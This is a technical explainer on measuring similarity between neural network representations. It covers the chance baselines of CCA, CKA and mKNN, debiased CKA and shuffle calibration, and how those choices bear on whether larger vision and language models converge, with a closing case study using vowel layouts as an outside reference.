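The sums from the earlier comparison of CCA and CKA also give their baselines, which are their average scores when the rows of Y are shuffled. After shuffling, the squared correlation ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² between any component of X and any component of Y is 1/(n − 1) on average. Mean squared CCA adds d² of these squared correlations and divides by d, where d is the width of both layers, so its baseline is d/(n − 1).

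CKA multiplies each overlap by λᵢμⱼ before adding. The average of its numerator is therefore (Σλᵢ)(Σμⱼ)/(n − 1), and dividing by √(Σλᵢ²)√(Σμⱼ²) gives

baseline of CKA = √(D_X D_Y)/(n − 1)

where D is the participation ratio, the estimate of how many directions the variance spreads over. For independent Gaussian data with the same variance in every direction, this comes to about d/(n + d + 1). That is the equal-width case of an approximation quoted by Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*.

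The baseline of mKNN doesn't depend on width. Each of an input's k neighbours in X has a k/(n − 1) chance of also being among its k neighbours in Y, so the expected score is also k/(n − 1).

| Index (n = 1,024) | Formula | d = 768 | d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared CCA | d/(n − 1), at most 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | d/(n + d + 1) | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| mKNN, k = 10 | k/(n − 1) | 0.01 | 0.01 |

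The value of 1 for CCA is an average over the 1,023 correlations that can differ from zero. Software that divides by all 4,096 neurons reports 0.25 instead, which is no more informative because any pair of that size would score 0.25. This division is why mean CCA peaks when d is near n and then falls in the tests in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, while PWCCA stays close to its maximum. RSA stayed near zero in the same tests because a correlation between two tables of distances is as likely to be negative as positive.

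*Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) reports similar problems with independent uniform data. As the researchers varied the number of points and dimensions, CKA, SVCCA and PWCCA scores covered nearly their whole range, and some unrelated pairs looked almost perfectly aligned. SVCCA's baseline depends heavily on how many components it keeps. With 20 components and 10,000 inputs, the settings Del and Fishel used for multilingual BERT, its baseline mean squared correlation is only 0.002.

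Real activations usually have a much lower CKA baseline than the table suggests, because most of their variance lies in a few directions. If the participation ratio is 20 in both representations, the baseline with 1,024 inputs is 0.02, whether the layers have 768 neurons or 4,096. Concentrated variance does not lower the CCA baseline, which remains d/(n − 1) unless some directions have no variance at all.

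Width still matters in practice. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* compares image models from two families, DINOv2 and AugReg. Within each family, the models differ in width but share training data and objective. On the same 1,024 images, the score that shuffled pairs could reach rose with the combined width of the two models (correlation 0.88).

In the dispute about multilingual BERT, Singh and colleagues compared layers of 768 neurons on 15,000 inputs per language, which gives a baseline of 0.05 for mean squared CCA and about 0.19 for the plain mean of the correlations. This baseline is the same at every layer, so it can't easily explain why PWCCA fell with depth. Muller and colleagues used 1,000 sentence pairs, for which CKA would have a baseline of 0.43 if the variance were evenly spread. The true baseline was probably far lower, but it may have changed from layer to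 layer. Shuffling the pairs at each layer would have measured any change.

Small samples and wide layers inflate CKA even when the two representations share a signal. Suppose half of each neuron's variance in X is shared with the matching neuron in Y and the rest is independent noise, with the same variance in every direction. With unlimited inputs, CKA would be 0.25. With 1,024 inputs, it is about 0.57 at a width of 768 and about 0.85 at 4,096. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proves that in this situation CKA approaches 1 as the layers get wider, however weak the signal is.

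### Reporting the best of many layer pairs

Researchers who compare two models often don't know which layers should correspond, so they commonly compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. This means comparing 144 pairs for two 12-layer models and 2,304 for two 48-layer models.

The highest of many chance scores is higher than a typical one. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest score among 4 layer pairs would be about one standard deviation above the mean, and the highest among 16,384 pairs (two models with 128 layers each) would be about four. Scores from neighbouring layers are correlated, which weakens the effect. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proves, without assuming independence, that the expected maximum over M pairs exceeds the mean by at most a constant times σ√(log M), where σ measures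 how much the chance scores vary. Deeper models have more layer pairs, so their highest score can be larger even if their representations are no more similar.

Chance raises the best CKA score only slightly unless there are few inputs. When no small group of inputs dominates, the standard deviation of a shuffled CKA score is at most about √2/(n − 1) for n inputs, or 0.0014 for 1,024 inputs. Even the best of 16,384 unrelated pairs would then score at most about 0.02 above the baseline.

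Differences in baseline between layers have a larger effect. Suppose one layer of a model has a participation ratio of 20 and another has 200, and we compare both with an unrelated representation whose ratio is 100. With 1,024 inputs, the baselines are 0.04 and 0.14, so the search will nearly always select the second layer. A deeper model is more likely to include such a layer. Larger models also tend to be both deeper and wider, so both kinds of inflation raise their scores.

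### Debiased CKA

The excess in CKA comes mostly from the diagonal of the table of dot products, which holds each input's dot product with itself. In random data with 4,096 neurons of variance 1, every diagonal entry is about 4,096, while the other entries are typically around 64 in size and can be positive or negative. Two unrelated tables therefore both have large entries on the diagonal and much smaller ones elsewhere, and this shared pattern raises their CKA score.

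Debiased CKA sets the diagonal to zero. Ordinary centring would partly fill it in again, so the method centres each remaining entry with slightly different divisors:

k̃ᵢⱼ = kᵢⱼ − (rᵢ + rⱼ)/(n − 2) + t/((n − 1)(n − 2))

where rᵢ is the sum of row i and t is the sum of the whole table. The score is then the cosine between the two corrected tables, as before. It can be slightly negative when there is no similarity. Kornblith and colleagues added this version in an update to their 2019 paper, but Murphy and colleagues note that ordinary CKA kept appearing in later work.

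Murphy and colleagues compared a random 1,024 × 1,024 matrix with other random matrices of 10 to 250,000 columns, and debiased CKA stayed at zero. The approximation they quote gives ordinary CKA a baseline that rises from 0.07 to 0.71 as the number of columns grows over this range.

They then compared two image classifiers, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, with brain recordings from people looking at the same pictures. They used 720 images for functional MRI (fMRI) and 1,854 for magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields of brain activity. The brain regions differ greatly in size. Averaged across the three participants, the primary visual cortex had 997 voxels (the small volumes in which a scanner measures activity), and one face-selective region had 112. As a control, they shuffled the images so that the brain response to one picture was paired with the network's response to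 another.

Shuffling lowered ordinary CKA only slightly for fMRI and made no difference for MEG. Debiased CKA was zero after shuffling, and with the correct pairing it was small but positive for some fMRI regions. It also showed that early visual areas best matched the networks' lower layers and later areas the upper ones, as in earlier research. Debiased CKA showed no alignment with MEG, so anyone using ordinary CKA without a control would have reported a similarity that had nothing to do with the images.

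Murphy and colleagues noticed that ordinary CKA gave different scores for shuffled recordings and random numbers of the same size. They suggest that the index also responds to a general pattern of brain activity, such as what fMRI data look like whenever people view pictures. A simpler explanation is that the variance in the recordings is less widely spread. Shuffling doesn't change the eigenvalues, so the average shuffled score depends only on how widely each representation's variance is spread, which the participation ratio measures. This ratio is low for the recordings because neighbouring voxels vary together. The researchers also tried random numbers that matched each voxel's mean and standard deviation. These scored like any other random numbers, which fits this explanation because the voxels still varied independently.

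The participation ratio also explains why adding noise can raise ordinary CKA. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) describes a case in language models where equal noise in every direction raised the score of the averaged token vectors, although the noise had nothing in common with the other representation. The study therefore uses debiased CKA as its main index.

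With many inputs, debiasing CKA removes nearly all of its baseline score. In *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026), debiased CKA between shuffled pairs was at most 0.00054 with 25,000 inputs and layers of 1,024 or 2,048 neurons. At those sizes, ordinary CKA could have a baseline as high as 0.04 to 0.08.

### When only some neurons are recorded

Researchers can usually record every neuron in an artificial layer, but only a small sample of the neurons in a brain. Sampling few neurons tends to lower the similarity score, while using few inputs tends to raise it. In *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) trace the lower score to the denominator of CKA, which compares each representation with itself.

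That self-comparison includes every neuron paired with itself, which makes the denominator too large. The numerator has no such pairs, because the two representations come from different neurons. Debiased CKA therefore underestimates the similarity of the full populations, by a factor of roughly

1/√((1 + (γ_X − 1)/Q_X)(1 + (γ_Y − 1)/Q_Y))

where Q is the number of recorded neurons and γ is the participation ratio of the full population. With 200 neurons recorded from each of two populations that have a participation ratio of 300, the factor is 0.40, so two perfectly aligned populations would score 0.40 instead of 1. The factor doesn't depend on how similar the populations really are.

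Chun and colleagues remove pairs of a neuron with itself, as well as pairs of an input with itself. In simulations, this recovered the true value even from small samples. The estimate is still slightly biased, because a ratio of unbiased estimates isn't unbiased. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) avoids this by using a related distance whose square has an unbiased estimator.

This correction can seem to fail when applied to a different question. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* added a common signal to two otherwise random matrices. The estimator from Chun and colleagues stayed near its maximum at every width, far above debiased CKA, probably because it treats the columns as a sample from a much larger population, where noise that is independent in each neuron would average out and leave only the common signal. That assumption makes sense for electrodes in a visual cortex.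 But when all 768 neurons of an artificial layer are available, each neuron's own variation is part of the representation, so debiased CKA is the better choice.

Kang and colleagues study the same loss through the principal components. With few neurons, the sample's components are mixtures of the population's true components. Only components above a certain strength stay recognizable. Weaker ones mix with the others and overlap less with the matching components in the other representation. This lowers both CKA and CCA (they compute CCA on the top ten components only).

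Their correction assumes that the population's eigenvalues follow a power law, i^(−1−δ), and finds the δ that best fits the observed eigenvalues. From this it calculates how much sampling should have mixed the components, then searches for the original overlaps that would produce the observed ones after mixing. It can recover only the leading components, because the weak ones leave too little signal in the sample. The assumed power law is common in brain recordings but may not hold for every layer of an artificial network.

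### Calibration by shuffling

All these corrections apply to particular indexes. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proposes a procedure that works for any index with a known maximum, including a maximum over layers:

1. Compute the statistic to be reported, s, with the correct pairing. If this is the highest CKA over all layer pairs, compute every pair and take the highest.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y, so that each input in X is paired with a random one, and recompute the whole statistic. When the second model has several layers, use the same shuffle for all of them.
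3. Repeat the second step, for example 200 times.
4. Sort the 200 shuffled values together with s and take the 95th percentile, which is the 191st of the 201 values. Call it τ.
5. The calibrated score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

A calibrated score of 1 still means a perfect match, and 0 means no more similarity than shuffled data would show. The procedure also gives a p-value of (1 + the number of shuffled values at least as large as s)/201.

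In the earlier example with a shared signal, the true CKA was 0.25, but the raw scores were 0.57 and 0.85. The corresponding values of τ are about 0.43 and 0.80. Calibration gives (0.57 − 0.43)/0.57 in the first case and (0.85 − 0.80)/0.20 in the second, and both are 0.25. In the study's own simulations, calibrated CKA closely matched debiased CKA.

Using the same shuffle for every layer preserves the correlations between neighbouring layers, so searching over layers can raise the top score by chance as much in the shuffled data as in the real data. Calibrating each layer pair separately and then taking the highest result raises the score again.

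The researchers tested the procedure on independent data, with 128 to 4,096 inputs, 128 to 2,048 dimensions, and both Gaussian and heavy-tailed distributions. On most indexes, raw scores rose with the ratio of dimensions to inputs, while calibrated scores stayed at zero. The share of unrelated pairs that passed as similar stayed at or below the intended 5%. When the researchers added a common signal, the procedure detected it more often as it grew stronger. When they added increasing noise to a signal in another test, raw scores stayed at about 0.4 to 0.6 even when no signal was detectable, but calibrated scores fell to nearly zero.

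One test of the search over layers used pairs of synthetic models, each with 2 to 128 unrelated layers and eight times as many dimensions as inputs. The highest raw CKA across layer pairs rose with the number of layers. Calibrating each layer pair separately did not stop the rise, but calibrating the maximum itself did.

About 50 shuffles were enough for a stable τ, though the paper recommends at least 200. For CKA, this took 20 milliseconds per layer pair on an old graphics card, because each shuffle only rearranges an existing table. CCA and Procrustes distance need a new matrix decomposition for every shuffle, so they are much slower.

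### Limits of calibration

The guarantee of at most 5% false positives holds only if the inputs are exchangeable, meaning that all pairings would be equally likely if the representations were unrelated. Grouped inputs violate this. If a dataset contains ten sentences from each of 100 documents, a full shuffle breaks up the documents, and the shuffled scores may be too low for a fair comparison. A shuffle that preserves the groups, for example by swapping whole documents, avoids this problem.

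Even with exchangeable inputs, the test is easy to pass, because the null hypothesis is that X and Y are unrelated and almost any common feature is enough to reject it. Two language models would pass if they were similar only in how they encode sentence length. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, all 204 pairs of vision and language models passed, on both global and local indexes. A small p-value therefore doesn't support a claim that two models represent meaning in the same way. Shuffling only among sentences of the same length would be a harder test, since any similarity due to length would survive the shuffle and count towards τ.

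Calibrating a maximum can also hide real similarity. Suppose one layer pair has a CKA of 0.40 and a baseline of 0.05, which gives a calibrated score of about 0.37. If we add a second pair with a score of 0.38 and a baseline of 0.35, the highest score is still 0.40, but the highest shuffled score rises to about 0.35. The calibrated maximum therefore falls to 0.08, although the first pair matches as well as before. Shi and colleagues show that this effect can remove or reverse a trend with model size. Fixing the layers in advance avoids the problem, as does using debiased CKA, whose baseline is zero for every layer pair.

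Calibration also does not change how an index weights directions or inputs. In the earlier example, one sentence was extreme in both languages, and CKA was 0.99 although the other 9,999 sentences were unrelated. The two extreme vectors stay paired in only about one shuffle in 10,000, so nearly all the shuffled scores are close to zero and the calibrated score is still about 0.99.

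## Whether larger models converge depends on global or local comparison

Calibration has most visibly affected the claim that AI models come to represent the world alike as they improve. Huh and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's idea that the things we perceive are shadows of ideal forms. On this view, a photograph of a cat and the caption "a cat on a sofa" are shadows of the same scene, so networks that learn only from images and networks that learn only from text should converge toward the same model of the world as they grow and are trained on more data.

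Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, gave the images to vision models and the captions to language models, and compared the representations. CKA showed only a weak trend, so they used mKNN with k = 10 and took the score from the best-matching pair of layers. This score was higher for language models that performed better, for example at predicting text.

The scores were low. *Back into Plato's Cave* repeated the measurement with the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA 3B and got 0.135, so an image and its caption share on average 1.35 of their ten nearest neighbours, compared with about 0.1 by chance. The case for convergence therefore rests on the trend in the scores. mKNN also tests less than the original argument claims. It checks only which inputs are nearest, whereas the argument's idealized learners agree on all distances, as Shi and colleagues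 point out.

### What survived calibration

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* repeated the experiment on the same 1,024 pairs with 204 combinations of 12 language models and 17 vision models. For each combination, it reported the score of the best-matching layers, before and after calibrating that score against shuffled pairs. The table shows how strongly each index correlates with the language model's capability.

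| Index | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with an RBF kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (48 combinations only) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

CKA and Procrustes distance are global indexes, which depend on the distances or dot products between all pairs of inputs, while mKNN is local. The study concludes that global convergence largely disappears after calibration while local convergence remains. A correlation of 0.45 is still a positive trend, but the 204 combinations involve only 12 language models, so it is hard to know how reliable the trend is.

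The same contrast appeared with 1,024 captioned videos. Calibrated CKA between language models and VideoMAE, a family of video encoders, showed no trend with model capacity. mKNN rose with language-model capacity for the two larger encoders but hardly changed with it for the two smaller ones.

The study proposes the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, a narrower claim that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours. It presents this as a refinement of the original Platonic hypothesis, not a refutation. If two spaces match in every distance, they must also have the same neighbours, so the Platonic claim implies the Aristotelian one. The reverse doesn't hold, because two spaces can have the same neighbours without matching in every distance.

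### Same neighbours, different geometry

In a hypothetical example, two models place six pictures along a line:

| | Cat 1 | Cat 2 | Dog 1 | Dog 2 | Truck 1 | Truck 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 100 | 101 |
| Model B | 0 | 1 | 100 | 101 | 10 | 11 |

Every picture has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so mKNN with k = 1 is 1. But model A puts dogs near cats and trucks far away, while model B puts trucks near cats and dogs far away, so linear CKA is 0.11, below the average of 0.2 for shuffled pictures. With k = 2, mKNN falls to 0.5, because the second neighbour always comes from another category.

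Two models' representations could also match in a weaker sense, with the same neighbours at different distances. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* tested this using CKA with an RBF kernel, where a small σ emphasises close neighbours. At σ = 0.1, raw scores were near 1 but calibrated scores were about zero. The study infers that models share neighbours but not the distances to them.

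This test is weaker than it looks because almost every off-diagonal entry is effectively zero in any model, which leaves CKA almost nothing to compare. *Back into Plato's Cave* reports an average cosine similarity of 0.80 between an image and its nearest neighbour in DINOv2. For vectors of length 1, as in the original protocol, the squared distance is 0.40, and the kernel gives that neighbour a similarity of exp(−0.40/0.02), or about two billionths. At σ = 0.5, the same neighbour would get 0.45, making the test more informative. Calibrated alignment at that setting was significant, but it levelled off and then declined slightly among the largest models.

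### Structure against geometry

You et al. object to comparing mKNN with CKA because the two indices differ both in whether they are local or global and in whether they compare relations between inputs or numerical distances. They therefore built measures for all four combinations.

To compare relations globally, You and colleagues use the minimum spanning tree, the set of n − 1 links that joins all n inputs into one network with the least total length. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. Across the 204 combinations, the calibrated score rose with capability much as mKNN did, and the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968. They conclude that convergence extends to global structure.

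To bring in distances, they kept the shared neighbours or links fixed and gave each one a weight:

w = exp(−|log(d_X/d_Y)|/τ)

Here d_X and d_Y are the distances in the two models, each divided by the 90th percentile of that model's distances. The smaller τ is, the more closely the distances must agree to get a high weight. If they differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 at τ = 1, 0.39 at τ = 0.1 and nearly zero at τ = 0.01.

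| τ | Share of local score kept | Share of global score kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The scores had to fall because a stricter test can only lower the weights. You et al. therefore rely on how the scores change with model capacity. This trend flattened as τ shrank, in both local and global comparisons. The same happened with 143 combinations of video and text models. They conclude that structure converges much more than geometry does.

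But some flattening would occur even if distances were converging. Suppose the typical mismatch shrinks from 20% in small models to 10% in large ones. At τ = 0.1 the weight rises from 0.16 to 0.39, but at τ = 0.01 it is close to zero in both. The figures in the table suggest that shared neighbours typically differ in distance by about 10 to 20%, so the strictest settings mostly miss improvements in that range.

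The global half of the argument has a more serious problem. Shi and colleagues prove that a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In the example with cats, dogs and trucks, each tree has five links. The two trees share the three links within pairs and differ only in the two long links, which carry the global layout.

In 136 combinations of vision and language models, about 88% of the shared links joined an input to its nearest neighbour. The remaining links matched more often than chance in nearly all combinations, so the models share some structure beyond nearest neighbours. But Shi and colleagues could not establish that this additional structure grows with model size. The evidence that global structure converges therefore mostly reflects the same nearest-neighbour similarity that local comparisons already measure.

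### Comparing orderings instead of neighbour sets

*Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* proposes two indexes that also avoid numerical distances but use far more of their ordering. The triplet index takes a random input and two others, and measures how often both models place the same one of the two closer to the first. The quadruplet index takes two separate pairs of inputs and measures how often both models place the same pair closer together. For unrelated representations, both indexes are about one half, whatever the sample size or width, as long as ties are rare.

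A perfect triplet score is equivalent to a perfect mKNN score at every k from 1 to n − 2. Even then, the quadruplet score can be below 1. In the paper's example, four points lie on a line at 0, 1, D and D + 2, where D is large. Moving the last point to D + 1 leaves each point's distance ranking of the others unchanged, so the triplet score is 1. But the distances within the two close pairs are now equal, and the quadruplet score falls to 1/3.

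The triplet score is equivalent to mKNN only when the scores are perfect. With 1,024 inputs, about 2% of triplets involve one of the ten nearest neighbours, so an imperfect triplet score mostly reflects how the models order distant inputs. In the example with cats, dogs and trucks, the triplet score is 0.53, close to chance, although mKNN with k = 1 is perfect. The triplet score is therefore a good candidate for testing global convergence without the width problem of CKA.

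The paper tested images and text with three sizes of CLIP, which is trained to match images to captions. Both ordinal indexes rose with model size, while CKA fell between the medium and large models, as the width also increased from 512 to 768. These results illustrate how the indexes behave, but they can't show whether models trained only on images and models trained only on text converge.

### Neighbours among millions of inputs

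Whether mKNN with k = 10 is local depends on the number of inputs. Among 1,024 inputs, ten neighbours are about 1% of the dataset, and the caption nearest to one about a sports car may be about another kind of vehicle. Among millions of inputs, the nearest caption could be about the same model of car, while the nearest image could show a different car in the same pose.

*Back into Plato's Cave* tested this by searching for neighbours in much larger collections. For DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, mKNN with k = 10 fell from 0.135 with 1,024 candidates to 0.008 with 15 million. Most remaining matches in the larger collections were near-duplicates that the researchers had failed to remove. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept much more of their agreement, so adding candidates doesn't inevitably cause such a large fall. When k was set to 1% of the collection, agreement between image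 and text models stayed about the same as the collection grew.

The original agreement could be coarse. Suppose two models sort 1,024 inputs into the same 14 equal categories but agree on nothing within a category. Each input then has about 72 others in its category, so two random sets of ten neighbours from that category overlap by 10/72, or 0.14, on average. DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA scored about the same. The real models probably agree on more than 14 categories and less cleanly, but we can't rule this case out from the score alone.

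The trend towards greater similarity among more capable models also depends on the neighbourhood size, k. With a million candidates, the trend disappeared at k = 10 and returned when k was 1% of the collection. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* had found that the trend was clearest at k = 10 among 1,024 inputs and flatter at k = 100, and took this to mean that the increase in similarity is concentrated at the finest scale. Together, the two results suggest that the increase is concentrated at neighbourhoods of around 1% of the data. These are small for a dataset of 1,024 inputs but coarse compared with what the models can distinguish.

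Shi and colleagues measured how quickly agreement falls as nested sets of captioned images grow from 256 to 16,384 images. At k = 10, doubling the number of inputs would halve a score due to chance. It lowered the score by about a third for vision–language pairs, about 14% for pairs of vision models, and less than 1% for language models that differed only in random seed. Shi and colleagues attribute the collapse in agreement at least partly to the change of scale. This doesn't really contradict *Back into Plato's Cave*, since both accounts imply that image and text models agree less at finer scales. The difference between the three rates suggests that this is a property of the models.

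Coarse agreement can also make global indexes high. *Back into Plato's Cave* compared vision and language models on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using detailed captions. Agreement between vision and language models was 83 to 92% of the agreement between two vision models under CKA, but only 51 to 58% under RSA with rank correlation. The three strongest components carried 80% of the weight in CKA. RSA was highest, at 0.75, with only those three components, and fell to 0.55 as the rest were added. Adding the weaker components also brought each model closer to its own full representation, so they weren't just noise.

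The researchers conclude that the gap is largest for fine structure, but their figures only partly support this. Within classes, RSA reached 77 to 85% of the agreement between vision models, about the same share as between class averages (0.79 against 0.94, or 84%). Most of the shortfall seems to appear when RSA ranks all pairs of images together.

### Did calibration remove a real trend?

The case against global convergence depends on the CKA trend disappearing after calibration. Calibrating a maximum over layers can hide real similarity, so Shi and colleagues used four families of language models to check whether this had happened. They measured the trend as the rank correlation between CKA and language-model size, averaged over vision models.

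| Family | Raw CKA | After calibrating the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In the first three families, the highest baseline grew at least as fast as the raw score. In Pythia, the raw score grew faster, and the trend remained after calibration. Baselines computed from each model separately, before any comparison, predicted the calibration thresholds well. When the researchers fixed the layers in advance, at mid-depth or at the last layer, the trend in calibrated CKA kept the same direction in all four families.

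This is good evidence that calibrating the maximum can remove a trend, but weak evidence of global convergence. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have only three sizes each, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. Shi and colleagues say only that the question remains open.

Debiased CKA avoids this problem and should have settled the question, but the two studies disagree. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* reports that calibration reduced the trend for debiased CKA from 0.65 to −0.01, while Shi and colleagues found that calibration changed the trend by at most 0.06 in any family. The second result is easier to explain, because with this many inputs, chance scores for debiased CKA vary so little that subtracting a threshold should hardly change the order of the models. One study measured the trend across all models and the other within families, but it isn't obvious how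 that difference could produce so large a drop.

The mKNN trend can also depend on preprocessing. The original protocol clips unusually large activations before scaling each vector to length 1. Without the clipping, the trends for BLOOMZ at mid-depth reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for mKNN.

### Do better models have to be more alike?

All of these studies test whether similarity rises with capability. *Back into Plato's Cave* extended the original comparison to 55 language models, including recent ones. On four tests of reasoning and knowledge, the models that outperformed the strongest one in the original study did not continue that study's trend. The line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' similarity to DINOv2 less accurately than their average similarity did. On two measures closer to text prediction, the trend partly continued. The levelling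 off appeared with all four sizes of DINOv2, which is some evidence against the possibility that using a fixed vision model limits the score.

Umar and Laio offer a reason why capability and similarity might come apart. They trained pairs of small networks on independent noisy datasets from the same source, then measured how well an input's nearest neighbour in one network predicts its neighbours in the other. For a simple linear network, they derived the correlation between the two representations. With S as the ratio of signal to noise and α as the number of training examples per input dimension, it is

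ρ = S/(S + 1/(α − 1)) for α > 1

With S = 5, the correlation is 0.94 at α = 4, 0.83 at α = 2 and 0.33 at α = 1.1. It reaches zero at α = 1, where the network has just enough freedom to fit its training data exactly, including the noise. As α drops below 1, the correlation rises again, then falls as data become scarce. The similarity between image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 also had a minimum near the point where they could just fit their data, and noisier labels made them less alike.

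Some networks with equal test error differed in how similar they were, and some groups with worse performance were more alike, so performance alone didn't determine similarity. The networks were small and each handled one kind of data, so the results don't directly test the Platonic hypothesis. But they show that a trend across model families could partly reflect the cleaner or more plentiful data that larger models are often trained on.

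### An artefact or two true answers

Part of the disagreement is an artefact. Width inflates raw CKA, so the original CKA trend overstated global convergence. Calibrating the maximum then probably overcorrected in some model families. Neither the raw nor the calibrated trend shows whether the global geometry of image and text models is converging.

The disagreement about neighbours is different because the measurements are compatible. As language models improved, at least up to those in the original study, the 1% of inputs closest to a given one overlapped more with the closest 1% in vision models. There is no such trend for the ten closest inputs among a million. Both measurements are called "local", but the first captures coarse similarity and the second captures fine similarity.

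This also limits the sense in which the Aristotelian hypothesis is a weaker form of the Platonic one. A perfect global match implies a local match, but real scores are far from perfect. If two models sorted images into the same widely separated categories but arranged the images within each category differently, their CKA would be close to 1 and they would share few close neighbours. When the match is imperfect, global similarity doesn't establish local similarity, so researchers have to measure each at a stated scale.

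## Choices made before any index is applied

Before computing any score, a researcher has to decide which inputs to include. When researchers searched for neighbours among millions of images and captions instead of 1,024, the similarity trend changed although the index stayed the same. Most studies of similarity indexes vary the networks and keep the inputs fixed, as Brown, Shapiro and colleagues point out in *Wild Comparisons*. Researchers often also have to decide how to group the inputs, because a row of X can be an average over many inputs, such as all photographs of dogs.

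Either decision can reverse a result. In the earlier example with two cats, two dogs and two trucks, linear CKA was 0.11. Leaving out any one category raises it to at least 0.99, because both models then have two tight pairs that are far apart. Averaging the two pictures in each category leaves CKA at 0.11 but lowers mKNN with k = 1 from 1 to 0, because the nearest neighbour must then be another category, and that category differs between the models.

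### Vowels as an outside reference

Usually nobody knows which set of inputs gives the right answer, because the arrangement of the inputs is what the researcher is trying to find out. Khaous and Wisniewski used vowels in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* because the arrangement of vowels can be measured without using the networks being compared. The two lowest resonances of the vocal tract, F1 and F2, reflect how high and how far back the tongue is. Software can estimate both from a recording, which gives each vowel a position in a plane and a distance to every other vowel.

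The researchers tested whether pre-trained speech models recover the layout of vowels in the F1–F2 plane better than spectral features, which describe a sound's energy at different frequencies and involve no training. The recordings covered fifteen languages, from Spanish with 5 vowel categories to English with 28. For each network, the researchers averaged the activations over all instances of a vowel, so the activation matrix had one row per category. They then used RSA with Spearman correlation to compare the distances between rows with the distances in the F1–F2 plane.

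| Compared with the vowel layout | Median RSA score |
|---|---|
| The layout itself, run through the same procedure | 1.00 |
| Pre-trained speech and audio models (8) | 0.90 |
| Spectral features (3) | 0.85 |
| Audio compression networks (4) | 0.84 |
| Raw resonance measurements (1) | 0.76 |
| Untrained speech networks (9) | 0.50 |
| An image model given pictures of the sound (2 versions) | 0.33 |

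### A scale with a floor and a ceiling

The speech models score 0.047 higher than the spectral features. To judge whether a difference is large, Khaous and Wisniewski compare it with the range between two controls. The ceiling is the score of the reference layout compared with itself, and the floor is the median score of the untrained networks. The two are 0.498 apart, so the speech models' lead is 9.4% of that range.

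Each index needs its own scale because untrained networks score 0.50 with RSA, 0.67 with CKA and 0.83 with a similarity score based on Procrustes distance. A raw score of 0.87 is therefore 74% of the way from the untrained score to the maximum with RSA, 61% with CKA and only 25% with Procrustes.

Other researchers can reuse both controls wherever they have an outside reference. The first control compares the reference with itself, and if the score isn't close to 1, something in the procedure is distorting the reference. The second uses untrained networks to show how much of a score comes from the architecture and inputs alone. Untrained networks set a stricter baseline than shuffling because they still preserve much of the sound's structure.

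A low score doesn't necessarily mean that information is missing. The raw resonance measurements include F1 and F2, along with two higher resonances, but score only 0.76 against the reference. The reference puts F1 and F2 on a perceptual scale and gives them equal spread. The raw measurements do neither, and they also use a different distance formula.

The scale has weaknesses too. Khaous and Wisniewski split the recordings in half and found that the two halves gave nearly the same layout (reliability of 0.968 to 1.000), but a consistent software error would appear in both halves and go undetected. The floor is also sensitive to rounding. Untrained networks give all vowels nearly the same direction in activation space, so single-precision arithmetic can lose the smallest distances. Switching to double precision changed one score from 0.79 to 0.89, though no score moved by more than 0.007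 at the layers the researchers report.

### Choosing and merging the vowels

The researchers drew 500 random sets of English vowels at each of several sizes to separate the effect of how many vowels were used from the effect of which ones. For each set, they measured how far HuBERT, a speech model trained without transcripts, led one kind of spectral feature.

| Vowels in the set | Average lead | Standard deviation across sets |
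|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.055 | 0.144 |
| 7 | 0.054 | 0.082 |
| 12 | 0.059 | 0.047 |
| 15 | 0.058 | 0.037 |
| 20 | 0.058 | 0.023 |
| 28 (all) | 0.059 | – |

The number of vowels hardly affects the average lead. But two random sets of five vowels gave leads that differed by 0.146 on average, over two and a half times the lead of 0.0545 they were meant to measure. If the leads were normally distributed, the spectral features would be ahead in about a third of these sets.

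The choice of vowels matters less as the sets grow, since the standard deviation falls steeply. Part of that fall comes from overlap, because two random sets of 20 share about 14 vowels while two sets of five share about one. Five vowels also have only ten distances between them, so a rank correlation is coarse and noisy. Some of the 0.146 probably comes from this noise and would appear with any vowels.

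Random sets may also be less sensible than those a phonetician would choose. When Khaous and Wisniewski kept only sets that were spread out about as much as the vowels of real languages, the standard deviation for five vowels fell to 0.113, still twice the average lead. Four statistics describing how a set covers the vowel plane explained only about 10% of the variation in the lead. Khaous and Wisniewski therefore recommend listing every category rather than summarizing the set.

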